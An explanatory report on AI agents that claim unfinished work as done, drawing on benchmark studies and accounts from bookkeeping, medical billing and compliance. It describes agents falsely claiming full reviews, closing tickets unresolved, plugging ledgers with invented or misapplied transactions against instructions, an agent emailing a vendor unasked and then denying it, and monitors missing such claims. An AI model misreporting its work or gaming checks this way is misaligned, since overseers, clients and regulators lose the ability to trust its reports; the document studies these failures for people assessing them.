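# When an AI Agent's Report of Finished Work Is False: Bookkeeping, Medical Coding and Compliance

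## What a report of finished work is, and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by using other software to do things like open files, enter records and send messages. Companies now give agents a good deal of office work, including bookkeeping, medical billing, compliance paperwork and customer support. At the end of a job, the agent sends a message or sets a status such as "reconciled" or "resolved", and someone then relies on that report to file a return, pay a bill or sign a certificate.

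In *Rogue agents*, Accounting Today's August 2026 collection of first-hand accounts, Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation described support agents at technology companies that closed customer tickets (records of individual problems) that should have stayed open. The agents marked tickets "resolved" without solving the problem or confirming that it had been solved. The customer thought the problem was being handled, the company's figures showed it as resolved, and nobody noticed the mistake until the customer came back, usually angrier. Johnson named no companies and gave no numbers, so this is one well-placed person's account of a pattern.

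### Claims, gaps, mistakes and lies

A completion claim is a statement or status indicating that a task is done, such as when an agent sets a ticket to "resolved". The claim is false if the records, or the agent's own log of its actions, contradict it. An undisclosed gap is a part of the work that is unfinished and that the final report neither mentions nor expressly claims is done. For example, a manager asks an agent to review forty contracts, and the agent opens thirty and summarizes what it found. Nothing in the summary is untrue, but the manager will assume it covers all forty.

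Researchers define false reports in slightly different ways. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" for a mismatch between the agent's claim and the state of the system it worked in, as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund but the airline's database has no record of one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) instead compares the agent's final response with its transcript. It uses "overclaim" for cases where an agent reports reading a file that it never opened, "omission" where the agent doesn't mention the shortfall, and "admission" where it acknowledges it. The two comparisons can give different results. If an agent requests a refund, receives a confirmation and reports the refund, its report matches the transcript even if a later fault prevents the payment.

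*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "unfaithful reporting", which includes claims that go further than the evidence supports. The paper adds that missing support does not by itself make a claim false. A claim counts as a false completion claim only if something contradicts it.

A false completion claim misdescribes the work, which makes it different from an ordinary mistake in doing the work. A clerk who posts the electricity bill to the rent account and reports the bill as posted has made a mistake but told the truth. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can also do a job successfully and describe it wrongly. The distinction is less clear with words like "reconciled" and "resolved", because they claim a result as well as an effort. If an agent tries to reconcile an account, fails without noticing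 and writes "reconciled", it has made a false completion claim through an honest mistake.

A lie requires a speaker who knows the truth and means to mislead, and logs seldom show whether an agent does either. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the software firm Sage, told Accounting Today about an experimental agent named Arthur. Arthur emailed a vendor to reschedule a delivery without telling Harris, then denied it and asked for proof. A person who did this would be lying. Arthur may have been lying too, or it may no longer have had access to the email when Harris asked; Harris does not say which. Either way, the answer was wrong and Harris could not rely on it. That is a good reason to leave intent out of the definition, as Smyth and colleagues do in theirs. Intent matters again when a court must decide what a company knew, because that depends on what its people knew.

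A status can mislead even when nobody misreports anything. Intercom sells a support agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and "assumed" when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in annoyance counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. So does a customer who asks for a person, is first asked for more details (an optional setting), and stops replying. Intercom publishes these rules, lets clients inspect the conversations they paid for, and drops the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, so it is hard to call this deception. But an assumed resolution means only that the customer stopped writing, and a manager who reads it as "fixed" may be wrong.

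### What "done" changes in three trades

A business records money coming in and going out in a ledger, which also shows the account each sum belongs to. At month-end the bookkeeper enters any missing transactions, then reconciles the ledger by comparing it with an independent record, usually the bank statement, and explaining every difference. Suppose the ledger shows $48,000 and the bank shows $50,500. If suppliers have yet to cash $3,000 of cheques and the bank has yet to credit a $500 deposit, those items explain the $2,500 difference and the records agree. If the bookkeeper can explain only $2,400 of it, the records do not agree, and the remaining $100 could be a typing error or a theft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists reconciling differences or reporting them among a clerk's duties, so a clerk who cannot explain the $100 must report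 it.

Marking an account "reconciled" changes the ledger, which is the business's system of record, meaning its entries count as the official facts. *Accrual Basis* (2025), the Illinois State Board of Education's month-end checklist for school districts, has the district then lock the month against further changes, produce its balance sheet and other statements, and report to the school board. Before the board, or the manager in a company, acts on the figures, there is normally a sign-off, in which a named person records their approval and that person or the firm takes responsibility for the work. Guidance in the Journal of Accountancy has a supervisor review the figures before they go out, paying particular attention to the exceptions that the preparers noted. This review is weak against a false "reconciled" because the report comes with no exceptions noted.

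Doctors write clinical notes in prose, but insurers pay on codes. A medical coder reads the note and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and procedures. When a diagnosis needs clarifying, the coder checks with the clinicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Records Specialists*. Reporting the note as "coded" changes the claim, the request for payment held in the billing system, and the billing office then sends the claim to the insurer. Under the federal regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, claim forms for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must generally carry a certification that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

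MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) describes how claims are handled in traditional Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Private contractors run each claim through automated tests, called edits, that look for missing information, duplicates and improbable billing. More than 4.5 million edits check for improbable billing, including one that would stop a bill for trimming 13 toenails. The edits compare a claim with payment rules and other claims, but never with the doctor's note. A contractor may ask for the medical records, but its staff review only a small number of claims by hand, so a wrong code that looks plausible will usually get through. By law, the contractor must pay a "clean" claim within 30 days or owe interest. If a later review finds an overpayment,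 the contractor tries to recover the money, a practice known as "pay and chase".

Compliance staff check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it and gather the evidence. Their work ranges from reviewing suspicious payments to preparing files for outside auditors, and much of it ends in a certificate. Under Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, staff must confirm, for example, that the inventory of the company's systems is complete and that multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) is in place. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification*, a law firm's guide, explains that the officer responsible for cybersecurity then attests to the state regulator that the company complies. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, guidance for insurance agencies, says that the highest-ranking executive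 also signs and that the agency must keep the supporting documents for five years.

Marking an item "complete" therefore changes the compliance file. The executives sign on the basis of that file, and the regulator relies on their signatures. Few chief executives will have counted the laptops themselves. New York also offers a form on which a company acknowledges noncompliance, so executives who know an item is unfinished can report it. If someone has falsely marked the item "complete", the executives do not know to use that form.

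### Why the error travels

Advani argues that false success is dangerous because it neither stops the work, as a crash does, nor alerts anyone, as a refusal does. Orders stay open and refunds never go out while everyone believes the matter is closed. The next step then relies on the reported status. Whoever prepares the tax return, for example, starts from the closed ledger and has no particular reason to recheck the bank statement. Each handover also leaves evidence behind. The bookkeeper keeps the bank statement on file and passes on only the word "reconciled", so people later in the process are less able to notice the problem.

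The problem remains when another agent takes the next step. Yang and colleagues note that an agent resuming a job in a fresh session depends on the record of earlier sessions, so a wrong assumption passes into its work as well. On large jobs, a main agent often delegates parts of the task to helpers called subagents. Smyth and colleagues quote an acknowledgement by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that its Opus 5 model can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

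How far the error gets depends on who checks the work and when. A software developer tends to find it quickly by running the program. In bookkeeping, medical coding and compliance, the first person with a reason to check may be outside the company, such as a tax inspector, an insurer's auditor or a customer waiting for a refund, and it can take a long time before they do. According to MedPAC, the programme that measures payment errors in traditional Medicare reviewed about 37,500 claims in 2025. The contractors process more than 1.1 billion claims a year, or roughly 30,000 for every one reviewed.

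Some evidence suggests that checking earlier helps. In Advani's data, false success was far rarer in simulated telephone-support tasks, where the customer could also check the state of the system, but Advani cautions that one such setting cannot show that the checking was the cause. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that agents' progress reports are useful as diagnostic evidence but unsafe as the sole authority on a task's status when trusted system events can supply the same information.

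### What to ask of a case

Six questions matter in a case of this kind. What did the agent, or the software or person in its place, report as done? What was true? Who relied on the report or signed for it? How was the error discovered, what were its consequences, and which check would have caught it?

In one example from Yang and colleagues, a developer asked a coding agent to repair a database that lacked some of its tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. In fact, the code discarded any block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block did, so none of them ran. The developer relied on the report, restarted the server and met the same errors. Yang and colleagues do not report the effort of fixing this case separately, but across the cases they traced, putting things right took on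 average 4.3 further messages from the user and just under 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The fixes were quick because the user was present and nobody had yet signed anything.

A state check would have caught it sooner. This check examines the system of record after the agent reports, to see whether the required result exists. Here, that means listing the tables in the database. A state check can confirm that a medical claim has codes, but not that the codes are correct. To check that, someone has to code the note again without seeing the first answer, then compare the two. Auditors call this reperformance, and it takes about as much work as the original job.

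Most of the same questions can't be answered from Johnson's support tickets, which is typical. There are few direct public cases of an AI agent's false report in bookkeeping, medical coding or compliance. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of real-world cautionary tales from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds, another that raced through a researcher's inbox deleting emails, and an automated drive-through that put bacon on ice cream. These failures were obvious, and none was a false report of finished work in the trades described above.

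Confidentiality explains part of the shortage. Bookkeepers must keep clients' financial records private, and the law requires coders to protect patients' information, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Private correction of errors probably explains more. Clerks who check the books may fix small errors themselves and typically take only major discrepancies to senior staff, according to the bureau. Under the procedure MedPAC describes, a hospital that spots a bad Medicare claim can send a corrected one, and the software replaces the old claim. Neither kind of correction requires a public announcement or a record of whether an agent had called the work finished.

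The public record draws heavily on enforcement actions and open disputes, and much of it concerns fixed software rules or people doing the work by hand. These cases are still informative, because an insurer who pays a false claim is in the same position whatever produced it. Each case should be labeled as proved, settled or alleged, because a settlement without an admission does not prove the facts, and an allegation is weaker still. The cases also cannot show how common false completion claims are, since they become public only when an outsider looked and was free to publish. Estimating that frequency requires experiments in which the researcher has both the agent's report and the log of what it did.

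## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

In OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with the agents' logs. In each run, an agent receives a folder of files and is asked to write a one-page brief, including a statement of what its review covered.

Three of the five tasks concerned software. Agents audited the security of a billing service, checked the settings of a company's cloud infrastructure, and decided whether a payments service was ready for release. In the other two, they vetted 240 mathematical proofs and turned a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan for its next stretch of work. Every task was feasible. Unlike in some earlier experiments, researchers did not break the agents' tools or withhold files they needed. Each task's folder also fit within the amount of text that any of the eight proprietary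 models could take in at once, with the largest filling 76% of the smallest limit.

Those eight models are from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and each ran in its maker's own software. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

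### What the logs showed

A file counts as "touched" if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing only the file's name is not enough. The standard is still generous, because an agent that read one such line of a forty-page contract would get credit for the whole contract. A run is complete if the agent touched every file.

For each incomplete run, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified the report as an admission, a false completion claim or an undisclosed gap. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds "misleading". They collected eight verdicts on each run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only left a gap, which does not affect the count of misleading reports.

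Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Across all runs, including the complete ones, about 55% of reports were misleading.

Some of the false claims were far from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. A report that leaves out a gap can be harder to fault, because what it does say may be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a program does not require reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of the files. Honest reports were possible on the same tasks. In one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of them line by line and named a large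 unread group as the main gap in its review, so a manager would know what still needed doing.

The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they did. The last three columns of this table are shares of each model's incomplete runs, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | False completion claim | Undisclosed gap | Shortfall admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
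| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
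| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 ranked best of the twelve models on false statements alone, but three-quarters of its incomplete reports were misleading. Claude Fable 5 finished the job more often than any other model, but when it didn't finish, it usually claimed to have done a full review. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models reported incomplete work more honestly.

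### What the unread files contained

An unread file does harm only if it contains something important, so the researchers measured the harm by planting one to four defects in each folder before the runs began. One defect was a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Another was a nightly backup that had been reporting success for weeks while part of it failed.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that did not disclose the gap in their review missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a shortfall missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

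Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim therefore does not itself cause the miss, but it removes the reader's reason to look again. The 1.8-fold difference also combines tasks of unequal difficulty, so some of it may reflect which tasks drew the most false claims.

Complete runs still missed nearly a third of the defects, so even a true report of completion does not mean the agent found every defect. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent had read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read the faulty line and still miss the defect. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof over multiple runs. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, then reported that every step was justified. The researchers suggest that the model recognized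 a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof it was given.

### Sharing the work among subagents

Agents skip fewer files when a large folder is divided among subagents. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600.

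Requiring delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models account for most of this rise, since the GPT models misled in more than 90% of incomplete reviews whether or not delegation was required.

These percentages come from demanding tasks, so they don't give the rate for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They also made the folders large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. Data from ordinary use is scarcer. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes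 where an agent departed from what its user wanted. That figure is a share of those episodes, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

### When the database is the test

In the June 2026 study of false success, Advani checked agents' claims against a database instead of a log. The study used 9,876 runs from a public test in which agents from eight model families handled simulated requests to an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. A program compared each system's final state with the required one, and 1,730 runs failed.

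Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for wording in which the agent claimed success, such as "has been processed", or admitted failure, such as "I cannot". Human readers checked 200 of the results and agreed with 91.5%. The method may still overcount false claims, because a run fails if any part of the required result is missing. An agent that issued a refund but forgot a second request could be counted as making a false claim even though the refund was real.

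False completion claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, so across all three settings the false claims came to 616, or about 6% of all runs. The 6% is the better guide to how many customers would be misled, while the higher figures show how often agents that failed a task claimed to have finished it. The share of failures that involved false claims also depended heavily on the model, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

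In the telephone-support tasks, where the customer could also check the system, false completion claims made up only 3% of failures (15 cases), and agents admitted 79% of their failures. The customer's checking may explain the low rate of false claims, since a customer whose phone still has no signal will presumably say so before the agent closes the case, but there are too few cases, all from a single setting, to be sure.

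The other half of Advani's study is now mainly of historical interest, because its agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps for shopping, payments and music, and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. That figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded "success" on finishing. The setup is still relevant to bookkeeping, because a status field in a database is much more like a "reconciled" entry in a ledger than a closing message is.

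### Why AI judges missed the false claims

Companies often monitor agents by having another AI model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs, with five different sets of instructions, and scored them using AUROC. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen run with a false completion claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run that truly succeeded. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

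The highest judge score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The message may have lowered scores because the judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. When they had to distinguish false completion claims from admitted failures, they scored between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than chance, because they rated the admitted failures as more likely to have failed. A company that ranked its agents by the judges' ratings would penalize those that admitted failure. Giving the judges a full specification of the task did not solve the problem.

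Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers to detect false completion claims from the words and pairs of words in a transcript. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training. Staff who read the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims, and half of the runs they read would be false alarms.

Advani compares that 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test contained false claims, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can catch only about 22% of those with false claims. AUROC does not depend on that share, so it is a better comparison, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

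The classifier detects only whether a transcript resembles earlier bad ones, so it can't confirm that a refund went out. Bad transcripts also look different in different industries. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought the score back to roughly 0.8. A billing office would therefore need confirmed examples of false reports before it could use such a classifier, and someone would have to check the records to confirm them. The judges in the study are also old by now, and newer ones may do better.

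### Current models and a second look

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two agents operate robot arms on 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent decided when it was finished, and an independent program checked whether it had succeeded.

In simulation, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. Both agents had the option of giving up, but Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed attempts that way. In the 23 tasks that Bai and colleagues examined for rechecking, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the result again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without doing so.

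Agents that falsely reported success often already had evidence of the failure. Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images the agent had received to a fresh judge, which recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model without the history of the attempt, so the model could apparently detect the failure when asked to check. This judge may have done better than Advani's judges because it was given pictures of the result, while they were given the agent's own account. The models and tasks also differed, and a detection rate alone does not show how often a judge would reject a genuine success.

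When the software checked each step and alerted the agents to failed grasps and placements, the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only slightly, from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can carry out each movement correctly and still not finish the task, just as a bookkeeper can post every entry without an error message and still have accounts that do not agree.

### Why agents do it

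The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at many tasks and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. If the grader sees only the final report, a confident claim to have reviewed every file may score better than an admission that forty remain. Ryan Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent success seeking" in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, and suggests that a model could learn it in training environments that reward it and carry it into real work.

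Some evidence suggests that rewarding apparent success in training leads models to make false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its earlier o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators but not correspondingly more accurate. But OpenAI's explanation concerns one model, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether it also applies to the models they studied. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different graders and compare their reports.

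OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, so the problem persisted, at least on long reviews. We can't tell from these results whether the training helped, because they don't include a version of GPT-5.6 without it.

It is also possible that no grader ever rewarded a false report. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the training tasks were easy enough, the model would always have done the work it reported. Training would then not have taught it the difference between finishing work and reporting it finished, and false reports would appear only when the work became long or tedious. This explanation fits the finding that simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims. It fits Advani's older AppWorld agents less well, since false claims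 made up 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest.

Both accounts can make it sound as if the agent deliberately deceives the user to get a better grade. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a good objection. Claude Opus will readily agree that a user dislikes being told that unfinished work is finished, and then go on doing it. A model whose goal was to satisfy the user would stop. The behaviour looks more like a habit, though training could still have instilled it. The objection rests on experience with the models, not on an experiment, but it suggests that asking an agent to be honest about its progress may not achieve much.

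The robot results suggest a less dramatic cause, that agents report what they expect to be true without checking. That could account for many of the false reports about dominoes and refunds. It fits less well with the agent that opened one proof and reported reading 240, because everything that agent had opened was already in front of it.

### What developers measure

Developers now measure the problem themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, the safety reports published with each release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, has sections on impossible tasks and on honesty.

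Honesty scores can measure different failings. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models under pressure, which meant being instructed to assert things it knew to be false. An agent that reports a full review after reading half the files has had no such instruction. A model could therefore do well on the pressure test and still report unfinished work as finished, or the reverse.

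The models also change faster than the tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on 9 November, two months after OverclaimBench came out. OverclaimBench doesn't cover these two models or GPT-6 Astra.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. It criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the results, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Smyth and colleagues kept their prompts neutral for this reason. If agents take more care when they think someone is watching,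 they will report unfinished work as finished more often in real offices than in the tests.

None of these tests took place in a billing office or a finance department. OverclaimBench's security audit covers the program code of a billing service, but the agents don't assign medical codes or send claims. Its tasks are closer to compliance work, where someone reads a large file of documents and writes a short conclusion. Advani's airline and retail tasks are the closest to the record-keeping in bookkeeping and medical coding, but the customers were simulated and no money moved. Real offices have review steps that these tests lacked, which could catch false reports. They also have large volumes of repetitive work, where skipping a file is tempting and people are unlikely to notice. The experiments show that current agents will report unfinished work as finished without being told to, but we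 can't use them to work out the error rate at a particular firm. Accounting benchmarks are more like real office work, because the agents in them work on a set of books.

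## Bookkeeping agents that make the accounts appear to agree

A company's ledger shows $47,365 in its bank account at the end of March, but the bank statement shows $48,210. The balances differ by $845 because a customer paid a February invoice for that amount and nobody entered the payment in the ledger.

The company uses accrual accounting, which records a sale when the company earns the money, even if the customer pays later. In February the bookkeeper therefore recorded $845 of income and added $845 to receivables, the account for money that customers owe. To enter the payment correctly, the bookkeeper should now add $845 to cash and subtract $845 from receivables. Income stays the same because the ledger already includes the sale.

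Suppose an agent does the reconciliation instead. It finds a deposit that isn't in the ledger, records it as "miscellaneous income", and reports the account as reconciled.

| | Before the payment | After the correct entry | After the agent's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $47,365 | $48,210 | $48,210 |
| Owed by this customer | $845 | $0 | $845 |
| Income from this sale | $845 | $845 | $1,690 |

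The agent's cash balance is correct, but the company has counted one sale twice, and a customer who has paid still appears to owe $845. The company will report too much profit, may pay tax on the excess, and will send the customer reminders. "Reconciled" is a false completion claim because the February invoice contradicts the agent's explanation of the difference.

### Which checks would catch it

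Most routine checks will pass. The ledger and the bank statement both show $48,210. The agent's entry has equal debits and credits, as every bookkeeping entry must, because it added the same amount to cash and to income. The balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes, also balances. The list of unpaid invoices matches the receivables total in the ledger because the February invoice is still in both. A state check that looks for the status "reconciled" and a difference of zero would also pass.

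To catch the error, someone has to ask what the deposit was for. Before accepting a deposit as new income, software can search the unpaid invoices for the same amount, and here it would find one for $845. The search works less well when a customer pays several invoices at once or a card company deducts a fee, so someone still has to look at the deposits it can't match. A reviewer could also read the payer's name on the bank statement, or check the entries in "miscellaneous income", which is usually a short list. Asking customers what they think they owe would expose the error too. If nobody does this, the customer will probably complain when the reminder arrives.

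Smith (2023), in *From the Editor's Desk*, a column for the University of North Carolina's finance staff, describes reconciliation as a tool for preventing and detecting errors and even fraud. Smith advises reviewers, among other things, to know the history of the transactions they are reviewing. The agent in the example did not know that history, or did not look it up. A reconciliation can detect errors only if the explanation for each difference comes from evidence, but an agent that can post entries can make a difference disappear without evidence.

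### A year of books for a real company

Agents made accounts appear to agree in AccountingBench, a test that the New York research company Penrose published in the summer of 2025. Its scores are out of date because the models it tested are now several generations old, but it is still one of the few tests to use a real company's books over many months.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test in which Penrose had AI models try to close the books month by month, using a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a human accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models could not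 close even one month, according to Lee in *AI In Accounting*, an accounting firm's summary of the study.

The models' books kept passing the reconciliation checks while the figures drifted from the correct values. According to Penrose, as quoted by readers in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

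Human bookkeepers also make entries only to force the totals to agree. They call such an entry a "plug", and one reader in the same discussion said plugs are very common, though not acceptable. Another reader would rather employ the few models that gave up than the ones that ignored their instructions. That is sensible, because a manager can act on "I can't explain this difference". A third reader doubted that models know when they are unsure, because they often answer "Absolutely" when asked about a wrong answer. For the $845 deposit, though, the agent doesn't need to judge its own confidence. It can follow a rule to record a deposit as income only after a search of the unpaid invoices finds no match.

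### How one error leads to the next

Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error carries over. Suppose the customer in the example buys the same service every month for $845. In April the customer pays the March invoice. The agent finds two unpaid invoices for $845, applies the payment to the older one, from February, and leaves March's open. The same thing happens in May. The customer always appears to be a month behind, even though every bank reconciliation shows no discrepancy.

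Eventually someone may decide that the customer will never pay and write off $845 as a bad debt. The write-off cancels the false income, so total profit over the period is correct. But the company has reported too much profit in one month and too little in another, possibly in different tax years, and its records show a loss on a customer who paid every bill.

When an agent closes a gap with an unrelated transaction, that transaction can no longer explain the difference it belongs to. This opens a new gap, and the agent has to force another match. Public Accountant reports that models in AccountingBench sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data and then struggled to undo the mistakes. As errors accumulated, the models stopped trying to correct them.

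Lee also mentions that the models tended to slip from accrual accounting into the simpler cash basis, under which a company records income when money arrives. This habit closely fits the $845 example. On a cash basis, an $845 deposit from a customer is income, so an agent that switches to this method by mistake will record the sale a second time, and the entry will look reasonable.

AccountingBench covers one company, and the 15% figure doesn't separate forced matches from ordinary mistakes such as putting a cost in the wrong category. The benchmark also tested models working alone. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no drop in the quality of the books. An accountant who knows the customers can recognize a payment the software misread.

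Software can also restrict what an agent may enter. Digits, which sells AI bookkeeping, says in a paper summarized by Public Accountant that its software blocks any category not on the client's own list of accounts. This reduces coding errors, but it would not stop the $845 entry, because most companies have an account for miscellaneous income.

### When an alert makes the problem worse

Telling an agent that a check has failed may encourage it to force a match if it can satisfy the check by changing the books. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment.

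Six models received sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from fictional businesses, along with the opening balances. The models had to write the ledger entries for each set, cite the documents behind them, and report a final balance sheet. Of the 710 sets, 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with a wrong total. The correct response to those was to identify the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

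For the other 480 sets, Tumpati and colleagues used a program to add the model's entries to the opening balances and calculate the resulting balance sheet, which they compared with the one the model reported. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 6.7%. In at least four cases out of ten, then, the model made adequate entries but reported a balance sheet that did not follow from them. The gap between the two rates was 26 to 31 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

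GPT-5 had almost no gap and reported the correct balance sheet most often, in 46.5% of cases. Grok-4.3's gap was also smaller, but this was because it submitted only 40% of the expected entries and reported a balance sheet largely consistent with that incomplete ledger. Comparing a model's report with its entries can't reveal entries missing from both.

Ordinary accounting software reduces the problem of contradictory balance sheets because it calculates the balance sheet from the ledger. The problem matters more when an agent writes its own summary of the accounts and a manager reads only the summary.

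The researchers then told three of the models about the mismatch. They might tell a model that it had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries produced $51,300. They did not give it the right answer, and it had one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same messages reduced the share of contradictory sets that the models identified correctly, by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen and 13 for Gemini. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the message directed the models towards making the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents could agree. This part of the experiment had only 23 contradictory sets, so the falls amount to about 12, 4 and 3 cases, and only Claude Haiku's is large. Still, the results are consistent with an agent treating a difference as something to remove.

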